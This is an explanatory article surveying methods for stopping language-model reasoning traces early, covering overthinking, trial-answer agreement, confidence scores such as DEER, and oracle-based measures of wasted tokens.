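# Reading signals in language model reasoning that show when to stop or continue

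## How reasoning models spend computation and how a trace can be stopped early

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, generally improves the answer, but it often runs longer than needed and sometimes stops too soon. Early stopping, also called early exit, means ending the trace from outside once some measurement suggests that more text would not help. Early stopping methods measure the model while it is still writing, using the answers it gives when interrupted, the probabilities it assigns to the next word, the values its layers compute, or the wording of the trace.

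### Why every token costs computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a thousand-token trace takes a thousand runs.

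Each run passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a vector of numbers for the current token, called the hidden state, based partly on the tokens before it. The vector from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* that a standard model repeats the full stack for each token it writes, even though some tokens are much easier to predict than others. The tokens of the question take less time to process because the model can process them all at once, whereas it has to write its output one token at a time. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) note in *EAT* that input tokens are priced lower than output tokens for this reason. They put a typical reasoning trace at more than 5,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred when a user prompts an ordinary model to work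 step by step.

What does the extra text buy? Within a single run, information moves only upward through the layers. A result that appears in the last layer cannot return to the first, so a calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must continue in a later run, and the written token carries the result across. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the trace as working memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recursion:

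Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ means appending. Only the text passes from one step to the next. Serving software caches results for earlier tokens, but only to save time, since the model could recompute them all from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time.

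*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) of fixed depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only what very shallow circuits can. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and trained models may fall well short of this. Still, the evidence on trained models is consistent with this result. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the models they were built from, and attributes the gains to longer context.

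So stopping a trace early can lose real work, but the trace's length is a poor measure of that work. A person at a whiteboard might do several sums mentally and write down only the last, or use abbreviations that mean something else to an onlooker. Levy and colleagues argue that both can happen in a model's trace.

A complete response has a fixed layout:

question → opening marker → reasoning trace → end-of-thinking token → final answer

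The end-of-thinking token is part of the model's vocabulary, and the model normally generates it when its own probabilities favour it. Outside software can also insert the token at any point, and the model will then usually write an answer from whatever reasoning it has. Early stopping requires only the ability to insert this token and a way to decide when to do so.

### Overthinking, underthinking and calibration

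Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. In an example from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), QwQ-32B-Preview was asked for 2 plus 3. It had the answer within 39 tokens but went on to write 901, containing 13 separate solutions. The extra reasoning only wasted computation in that case, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), which tracks answers from step to step in a trace, reports a non-trivial number of these changes.

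Shorter traces are not always better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on tasks such as sorting and addition. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 79% accuracy, while its relative Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and 70%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot show that the additional tokens caused the additional errors. When the same study capped output at 1,024 tokens, accuracy among reasoning models fell from 72% to 44%. How much reasoning a model needs depends heavily on the question. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace scored 95.9% on the part that checks for overthinking and 14.0% on the part that checks for underthinking.

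Underthinking means ending the reasoning, or dropping a line of it, before it has yielded what the answer needs. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model started a geometry problem with a workable approach, abandoned it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more across two dozen other approaches, and finished with a guess. A very long trace can thus contain too little useful reasoning. Two other language models that had seen the correct answer judged the first approach workable. In a check against known cases, this method of judging was right about 82% of the time.

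A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Reasoning models can be badly calibrated. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a test in which researchers interrupted five models on five benchmarks and took the first answer with a confidence score above 0.95. On average, 44% of those answers were wrong. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and taking the first high score in a long series tends to pick out flukes, but even so, a score of 0.95 clearly did not mean a 95% chance of being right.

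### The loop that the methods share

Dozens of stopping methods now exist, and they are more similar than they look. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests ten of them, reduces each method to four parts, written (S, π, G, τ). Let x be the question and r the prefix, the part of the trace written so far.

1. The checkpoint function S(x, r) returns 1 if this is a place to take a measurement and 0 if the model should just carry on. Checkpoints might fall at every paragraph break, every few hundred tokens, or wherever the model writes "wait".
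2. At a checkpoint, the method computes a signal, u = π(x, r). This could be a confidence score, an entropy, a trial answer or an estimate of how repetitive the text has become. (The survey's word for π is "verifier".)
3. The stopping rule G(u, r) turns the signal into a decision, 1 for stop and 0 for continue.
4. On a decision to stop, the method applies the intervention τ, usually the end-of-thinking token, and the model writes its final answer from the prefix.

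If the stopping rule never fires, the model finishes its trace and answers as usual. The computation a method uses includes generating the reasoning tokens, the final answer and any text the model needs at checkpoints to produce the signal.

A question from the records of *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows the loop. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The total splits into 18 parts of 9 years, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. Without interruption, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and then answered correctly in 5 more.

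Dong and colleagues placed checkpoints after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 reasoning tokens. At each one they copied the prefix, appended the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. The original trace was unchanged, so reasoning could resume from the same point. The seven trial answers, each four or five tokens long, were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The first two give Allen's present age, which is one step short of what the question asks for, and the next two are wrong.

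Suppose a stopping rule ends the trace when two trial answers in a row agree. It stops at 128 tokens and returns 99, which is wrong. A rule that reads the same signal at the same checkpoints but requires three matching answers returns the right answer, 109, but only at the 1,024-token checkpoint. After counting the tokens used for the seven trial answers, it saves fewer than ten tokens out of 1,065. A flat cut-off at 512 tokens would have given the right answer using 517 tokens, less than half the full total, while a flat cut-off at 256 would have returned 112, which is wrong. Nobody could have known beforehand which cut-off to choose, and one question is not enough to rank these rules.

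### Where the signals come from

Methods differ most in the signal they use, and Nguyen and colleagues sort signals by source. Some come from inside the model, most often from its hidden states, which a small trained classifier called a probe can read. The model has already computed them, so reading them requires no additional text, but a probe trained on one model or one kind of question may not work on another.

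Other signals come from what the model writes or would write next. Complete trial answers, as in the age problem, are easy to interpret because they have either stopped changing or not. A trial answer takes few tokens when it is a number, but it can take thousands for a programming task, and two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing.

Token probabilities can indicate when to stop without the model writing out an answer. In the *EAT* method, Wang and colleagues append the end-of-thinking token after each line of reasoning and measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) instead asks the model whether its reasoning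 so far is sufficient. According to the survey, both approaches take more computation than reading hidden states but less than generating full trial answers.

Signals can also come from the wording of the trace. For example, a method called PUMA uses a trained detector to flag reasoning steps that add nothing new, then checks a trial answer before it stops. The categories overlap in practice. Dong and colleagues describe the 2025 method DEER as using the confidence of trial answers, while Nguyen and colleagues group it with methods that need no complete answer, because it evaluates only a short continuation.

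### Stopping a trace and changing it

All of this assumes that the method doesn't change the trace before stopping it. Nguyen and colleagues call such methods prefix-preserving, meaning that every token before the stopping point is one the model would have written anyway. These methods are the main subject here. They are practical to study because a researcher can record a full trace once, replay it, and work out where each of several rules would have stopped and what answer the model would have given there.

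Many other methods shorten reasoning by changing its content. Some intervene during generation, by blocking words such as "wait" that tend to open another round of checking, or by shifting the hidden states towards a terser style. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead penalised words that signal a change of approach, so that the model would stay with one line of reasoning for longer. The other common approach is to retrain the model. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on streamlined versions of its own solutions and cut its output on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 48.6% without loss of accuracy. Once a method has altered the trace, there is no original continuation to compare it with, and any effect on accuracy combines the effects of changed content and changed length. A few methods both stop the trace and alter it. NEAT monitors neurons associated with the natural end of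 reasoning, stopping the trace when their activity is strong and suppressing reflective words when it is weaker.

### From skipping layers to shortening traces

Early exit predates reasoning models and at first concerned network depth. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced a halting unit whose output sets the probability that computation continues, and *BranchyNet* (2017) added exit branches partway through a classifier so that easy inputs could leave early. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used a similar method to cut the average computation of image classifiers by more than half without losing accuracy. They distinguished wasteful from destructive overthinking and found that an earlier layer had the right label in up to about half of a network's errors. Schuster and colleagues applied early exit to text generation in 2022,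 skipping the remaining layers for a token once an intermediate layer was confident enough, with speedups of up to three times. Newer models seem to have fewer layers that can be skipped. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, used an idealised rule that could compare each layer with the final one, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the rule skipped 4.69% of the layers in Llama2-7B and 0.18% in Llama3-8B, although OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model was an exception to the trend at 7.26%. By then much of the interest had moved to the length of the trace, where stopping removes whole tokens instead of reducing the computation for each one. The early methods of 2025 began with budget forcing, which inserts the end-of-thinking token when a fixed allowance runs out. DEER replaced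 the fixed allowance with trial answers at words such as "Wait", and *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a probe on hidden states to decide when an intermediate answer was good enough to keep.

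## How much of a reasoning trace the answer needs

A stopping signal has to predict how the accuracy of the answer would change if the same trace grew longer. Comparing long traces with short ones cannot show this, because models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) treats the choice at each checkpoint as a comparison between the model's chance of being right if it answers now and its chance of being right if it finishes the trace. Stopping improves expected accuracy only if the first chance is higher. In the paper's example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer given now has a 75% chance of being right in one trace and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 points in the first trace and lowers it by 25 points in the second, yet a signal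 that predicts only the final outcome has the same value for both.

### Cutting one trace at many points

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy along a trace with a procedure called step-wise truncation probing. A model first writes a complete trace. Software splits the trace at blank lines and merges neighbouring pieces until they average about 256 tokens. At each boundary, it ends the reasoning and has the model write 16 separate answers from the text so far. The share of correct answers is the accuracy at that cut. Every cut uses the same trace, so any difference in accuracy comes from how much of the reasoning the model is given or from chance in the 16 answers.

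Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens kept at cut k and P(k) the accuracy there. Cut 0 keeps no reasoning and cut n keeps the whole trace. If k* is the earliest cut at which accuracy reaches its highest value, the two measures are:

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose a trace of 1,600 tokens gives these (invented) results at five cuts:

| Reasoning tokens kept | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
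|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Accuracy first peaks at 400 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 1 − 400/1,600, or 75%. The accuracy degradation is 14/16 − 13/16, or 6.25 percentage points. If one of the 14 correct answers at 400 tokens had been wrong, the peak would be at 1,200 tokens and the ratio would be 25%.

### Waste and harm by subject

Guan and colleagues applied the procedure to six open-weight models and 963 questions. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 92,448 traces and tens of millions of trial answers. The questions came from AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

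| Questions | Accuracy after full reasoning | Mean reasoning tokens | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy after full reasoning was 9.03 points below the peak. Most late steps did not change measured accuracy. Among those that did, drops became more common relative to rises, and in some stretches drops outnumbered rises.

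Reasoning past the peak can be wasteful without doing much harm. On MATH500, the models wrote nearly four-fifths of their reasoning after the peak but lost less than two points. Many of these problems needed little reasoning, since the models got 69% of them right with none, compared with 37% on GPQA-Diamond. On GPQA-Diamond, a smaller share of the trace came after the peak, but the measured loss was 17 points.

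The small loss on MATH500 is partly a ceiling effect, since models that finish at about 95% could have been at most about five points more accurate earlier. AIME is a fairer comparison with GPQA-Diamond because final accuracy was similar on the two, and the loss on AIME was still under five points. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast using a different test. After gpt-oss-20b had given a correct trial answer, its later trial answers were wrong 3.62% of the time on MATH500 and 13.33% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Answer format may explain some of this, because a model can guess the right letter out of four on GPQA-Diamond but is unlikely to guess an AIME answer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

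Traces for the same question also vary widely. When the same model answered a question twice, the overthinking ratios of the two traces differed by 20 points on average, and the accuracy degradation by 10. Knowing that a question is easy is therefore not enough to decide where to stop.

### How much of the peak is luck

Both measures depend on finding the highest of many readings. Each reading is a rough estimate from 16 answers, so the highest is usually one that chance has pushed up. Accuracy degradation also can't be negative, because the reading at the end of the trace is included when finding the peak.

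If the model's true accuracy stayed at 60% throughout a trace with 23 cuts, about the number in an average GPQA-Diamond trace, the best reading would be around 82% by chance alone. The measured degradation would average about 22 points even though accuracy never fell. Real averages contain much less of this noise because on many traces the model's answers are almost always right or almost always wrong, so the readings hardly vary. The bias should be worst where accuracy is middling, which is another reason to treat the 17 points on GPQA-Diamond with caution.

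Guan and colleagues tested this by recalculating both measures with fewer answers per cut:

| Answers per cut | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.69% | 11.07 |
| 8 | 69.09% | 9.87 |
| 12 | 66.22% | 9.34 |
| 16 | 64.34% | 9.03 |

Both columns are still falling at 16 answers, so the true values are probably lower, though the table does not show by how much. The location of the peak is also uncertain. It stayed at the same cut 85% of the time with 12 of the 16 answers, but only 52% of the time with four. The paper gives 95% intervals of 63.1% to 65.6% for the ratio and 8.36 to 9.72 points for the degradation. These intervals account for variation in which questions and traces were sampled, but they hold the trial answers fixed, so they leave out the bias from using only 16 answers.

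Measures that avoid picking a maximum still find a lot of waste. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, took a trial answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which every trial answer matched the final answer, whether or not the final answer was right. The tokens after that point made up 54% of the reasoning on a set of hard problems and 64% on a broader set. *Settle* (2026) applies a stricter test by finding the first position from which the answer is correct at every later reading. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B reached such a position before the end in 87.8% of its traces, typically about a fifth of the way through.

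However, the amount of waste depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for the first point at which software could extract the correct answer from the text. The median share of text after that point was 92% on CogniLoad, a set of synthetic reasoning puzzles, and zero on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and two logic benchmarks. A zero means the answer appeared only at the end of the text, though forcing a trial answer might have produced it sooner.

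### What perfect stopping could save

Guan and colleagues also used their measurements to work out the best result that different kinds of control could achieve. Their hindsight oracles are rules that use the correct answers, which no real system has, to choose where to stop. One oracle decides for each question whether the model reasons in full or not at all. Another sets a token cap for each question and applies it to all 16 traces. The most flexible oracle picks a separate stopping point for every trace.

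Each oracle solves the same problem. It has an average budget of B tokens and makes a choice aᵤ for each unit u, where a unit is a question or a trace. The choice costs cᵤ(aᵤ) tokens and gives accuracy rᵤ(aᵤ). With N units, the best achievable accuracy is

F(B) = max (1/N) Σ rᵤ(aᵤ), subject to (1/N) Σ cᵤ(aᵤ) ≤ B

Plotting F(B) for every budget gives a Pareto frontier, a curve that no method of the same kind can beat on the measured data. Full reasoning scored 72.3% in these measurements, and the frontiers compare with it as follows:

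| What the oracle chooses | Share of full budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Share of full budget needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to reason, per question | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| A token cap, per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| A stopping point, per trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

The order of the rows was certain before the experiment. A cap of zero is the same as not reasoning, and a very high cap is the same as reasoning in full, so caps can do everything the yes-or-no choice can. Separate stopping points can likewise reproduce any cap. The experiment measures the gaps between the rows, which are large. Most of the possible saving comes from choosing how much to reason, and a good part of it comes from stopping traces of the same question at different points.

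The 14.2% is an average budget across questions, so it does not mean that a typical trace could stop a seventh of the way through. The oracle can skip reasoning on questions that the model gets right without it, or never gets right, and use those tokens on others. The bottom row is also the most optimistic of the three, because its oracle gains the most from luck. It can pick the luckiest reading on every trace, while the yes-or-no oracle has only two options per question, each measured with 256 answers.

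The same data form a benchmark called OTBench. Developers can train a stopping method on some of the questions and test it on others against the frontier for its kind of control. Guan and colleagues adapted one public method of each kind: ThinkSwitcher for the yes-or-no choice, Predictive Scheduling for caps, and ThinkBrake for stopping during the trace. All three fell below their frontiers, even though OTBench counts only reasoning tokens, not any computation a method uses for its signal.

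Unnecessary reasoning can be hard to recognize until afterwards. Stopping Qwen3.5-9B once its answer no longer changed would have kept every answer while using 35% to 44% of the tokens. Lorup also tried a rule that needs no hindsight, stopping once three trial answers in a row agreed, but this lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points. *CALM* (2026) reports a larger loss with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, where trial answers were 46.0% accurate when they first agreed, compared with 56.4% after full reasoning.

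### When more reasoning loses a correct answer

Extra reasoning can waste tokens, which costs money, or lead the model to abandon a correct answer, which makes it less reliable. A method can reduce one problem without reducing the other. *Thinking Past the Answer* separates them by finding the first prefix of the trace from which the model gives the correct answer. The reasoning after that prefix is verbose (merely wasteful) if the final answer is also correct, and harmful if the final answer is wrong. To get a trial answer after each line of the trace, the experimenters appended a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem".

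Most of the models in these tests reason about images, but the paper also covers text. Qwen3 got 55.8% of GPQA questions right after full reasoning, and 77.9% when an oracle stopped it at the first point where its trial answer was correct. On AIME2025, the same oracle raised its score from 58.3% to 91.7%. These gains probably overstate the harm of reasoning past a correct answer. The oracle counts a question as correct if any trial answer along the trace is correct, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps, so a model that wavers between four options has many chances to land on the right one.

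Lucky guesses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but in the paper's image tests it affected 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways. The paper also reports that changing the random seed, the interrupting sentence or the software that reads the answers left the ranking of questions by first correct prefix largely the same. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but having many tries is still an advantage.

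Some of the losses are clearly real. In one trace, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation. Another model classified 4,842 harmful traces by type of error and mostly found faulty logic or misread images. Arithmetic errors were never the largest category.

A rule that stopped reasoning after five unchanged trial answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell by about two points. Under such a rule, the model can continue past a correct answer and then stop at a wrong one that happens to repeat.

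Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of the reasoning directly. They gave two 32-billion-parameter models 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, software appended "Wait" to keep it going. The marginal benefit is the gain in accuracy from another 500 tokens:

MU(t) = Acc(t + 500) − Acc(t)

For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the marginal gain in accuracy started at 3.2 points and fell slightly below zero beyond 12,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The rise is clear, but the final drop is only about half a problem out of 60. The best token budget also varied with difficulty. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for easy problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

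The same paper counts how often answers change from right to wrong (harmful flips) or from wrong to right (helpful flips) as the token budget grows. It reports that harmful flips first outnumber helpful ones at about 7,000 tokens, by 1.09 to 1, and that the ratio reaches 7.55 to 1 at 16,000. These counts do not fit the paper's accuracy figures, so the crossover at 7,000 tokens is weak evidence. From 8,000 tokens onwards, the paper lists 61 harmful flips and 43 helpful ones, which would leave 18 fewer correct answers and lower accuracy by 30 points. Reported accuracy instead rises slightly over that range, from 53.8% to 54.9%.

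Forcing a model to continue may also cause errors that it would not make otherwise. As a check, Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked at 312 traces that had passed 8,000 tokens without forcing, and found that accuracy fell with length there too. But the longer traces came from different problems, probably harder ones.

Zhou, Rong and Lin show how misleading such a comparison can be. They followed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harder MATH-500 problems between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among the traces still running fell by 4.4 points, even though better answers in the traces that continued added 20.0 points. The fall came entirely from traces that finished and left the group. Most of those were correct, so losing them lowered accuracy by 24.4 points.

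To measure harm more directly, they took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct trial answer, chosen without regard to how the trace had ended. The model generated four new continuations from each point. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. All four kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, so the losses came from a small number of problems. An oracle that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint gained only 1.8 percentage points with this model and 2.5 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Guan and colleagues measured a similar degradation of 2.82 percentage points for the larger model on MATH500.

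A low token cap can make the harm from reasoning too long look greater than it is. In *Settle*, hindsight stopping raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 94.4% with a cap of 8,000 tokens, but only from 94.0% to 95.4% with a cap of 16,000. Most of the larger gain probably came from traces that were cut off at the 8,000-token cap.

On mathematics, then, several methods show that continuing lowers accuracy by a few points at most. The larger losses on science questions have been tested less thoroughly. Zhou, Rong and Lin used only mathematics problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, Nguyen and colleagues stopped traces at random points on several kinds of question and also found slightly more reversals from right to wrong than chance would produce.

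Zhou, Rong and Lin also inserted a sentence with a claim of an earlier mistake and a wrong answer at 90 points in traces where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer. Only 32.2% of the trial answers taken immediately afterwards were correct, but when the model continued reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct.

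## Signals from trial answers and their probabilities

A trial answer is the most direct evidence during a trace, but a model can give a wrong one and still finish with the right answer, as happened in the test with planted mistakes. Stopping methods therefore use a further sign that the answer is ready. Some check whether the same answer keeps appearing. Others measure how much probability the model gives the answer, and those that use the least compute don't need a complete answer.

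### Agreement between successive answers

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, took a trial answer after every sentence of finished traces, always using the most probable token to avoid randomness. Their answer convergence ratio is the share of the trace needed to reach the point where the answer stops changing. If a trace has ten sentences and the answer stays the same from the seventh onwards, the ratio is 0.7.

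Liu and Wang report that models solving mathematics problems typically settle on their final answer after about 60% of the steps. This point varies widely between individual traces. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it most often came later, at around 80% of the steps on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 90% on AIME. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it most often came near the start because reasoning rarely changed the answer.

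Nobody can calculate this ratio during a trace, since it depends on answers that the model has not given yet. Liu and Wang's practical substitute is to stop once a fixed number of consecutive sentences give the same answer. It had very different effects on different tasks:

| Questions | Accuracy after full reasoning | Accuracy with the agreement rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
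| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

The paper's summary describes little or no loss of accuracy. That fits the first two rows and roughly fits another of the paper's methods, which uses hidden states. But on the harder questions, the agreement rule stopped far too soon.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, turned agreement into a score. Their software, Dynasor, interrupts the model at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, by inserting a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer. Dynasor records the answer that follows, deletes the interruption and lets the reasoning resume. If yⱼ is the j-th trial answer, the score at checkpoint k is the share of the last w answers that match the newest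 one:

Cₖ = (1/w) Σ I[yⱼ = yₖ], summed from j = k − w + 1 to k

Here I[yⱼ = yₖ] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Dynasor stops the trace once the score reaches a threshold. It ignores any trial answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", which suggests that the model is still unsure.

In the earlier problem about Allen's age, the seven trial answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. With w = 3, the score is 1/3 at the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints, 2/3 at the sixth and 1 at the seventh. A threshold of 0.6 would stop the trace at the sixth checkpoint, after 768 tokens, with the right answer. With w = 2, Dynasor would wrongly return 99, as the earlier two-answer rule did.

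This score belongs to a family of certainty scores called Certaindex. Other versions cover systems that write several traces for the same question or use a separate model to grade them. On questions the model could solve, a higher Certaindex correlated with less remaining work. The correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 across the combinations tested. Fu and colleagues report that Dynasor reduced computation by up to 50% without losing accuracy, but their tests included systems with several traces, where agreement is better evidence.

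To measure how often reasoning changes the answer, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, took a trial answer before the first sentence of each trace and after every sentence. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries on average, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The rate varied widely by task. The answer changed at some point in about 2% of tasks that involved choosing a software tool, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, so the model usually did not have its final answer at the start of a mathematics problem.

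Many of the changes were brief. On the numerical problems, Qwen3-4B changed its answer 7.15 times per trace, but this fell to 1.64 when Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only after it lasted several sentences. This smoothing uses only past answers, so a stopping method could apply it while the model is still reasoning.

Datta and colleagues then compared two stopping gates, rules that score each point in the trace and stop when the score passes a threshold. One gate draws its score at random, and the other uses a probe on the model's hidden states, trained to predict whether the current trial answer will match the final one. The probe gate saved about 500 tokens per query while lowering accuracy by less than 2%, a better tradeoff than random stopping. Saving 1,000 tokens on numerical problems lowered accuracy by about 4%. The probe predicts agreement with the model's final answer,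 which may itself be wrong.

### Why a stable answer can be unfinished

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) took a trial answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In 1,477 of these traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row with no hedging words. The first answer to repeat in this way was correct 50.5% of the time, while the finished traces were correct 90.7% of the time. On one MATH500 problem, the model gave the trial answer 37 ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

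One explanation is that an interruption forces the model to produce an answer whether or not it has worked one out. Mo and colleagues tested this by interrupting the same prefixes with two differently worded requests. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall, so many early answers seem to be placeholders that depend on the wording of the request.

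Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the model had repeated a wrong answer. In 57% of them, the model had not yet converged on any answer, and in another 19%, the format of the request caused the repeated answer. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only 25%. These cases came from a test that required only a short run of matching answers, which probably made unfinished reasoning more common.

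Repeated answers along one trace are also weaker evidence than matching answers from separate traces. A common way to improve accuracy is to generate several traces separately and take the most frequent answer, because an error in one trace need not appear in the others. Successive trial answers from a single trace share nearly all of their reasoning, so they can repeat the same error.

Requiring a longer run of matching answers helps, but it uses up most of the saving:

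| Matching answers required | Stops at an answer the model would later abandon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matching answers, the rule stopped 216 times at an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases it kept a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected, and in only 16 it saved a correct answer that the model would have lost. In the other 45, both the early answer and the later one were wrong.

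Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 agreement rules against three standards set in advance. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point and required a 10% saving, while the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. No rule met any of them. How far the rules fell short depends on how the results are averaged. The main analysis gave small competition sets as much weight as MATH500, but when every problem counted equally, the best rule that lost no more than one point saved just under 10%. All the problems were competition mathematics, so agreement may work better elsewhere, as it did on Natural Questions. DEER, which uses confidence instead of agreement, met all three standards.

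### Confidence in one answer

When a model writes a trial answer, it also computes a probability for every token it might have written. Two identical answers can therefore differ in how strongly the model favoured them. To get one number from an answer of n tokens, DEER averages the highest probability at each position:

C = (1/n) Σ maxₐ pₜ(a), summed from t = 1 to n

Here pₜ(a) is the probability of token a at position t. If the highest probabilities at each position in a three-token answer are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, confidence is 0.98. If they are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98, it is 0.89.

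Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it generates "Wait", a word that often marks the end of one line of reasoning.
2. Software replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software calculates C. If C is above a threshold, typically 0.95, it inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its response. Otherwise the software deletes the trial answer, restores "Wait" and lets the reasoning continue.

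In the first tests, on four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks. They report traces 19.1% to 80.1% shorter, with accuracy 0.3% to 5.0% higher.

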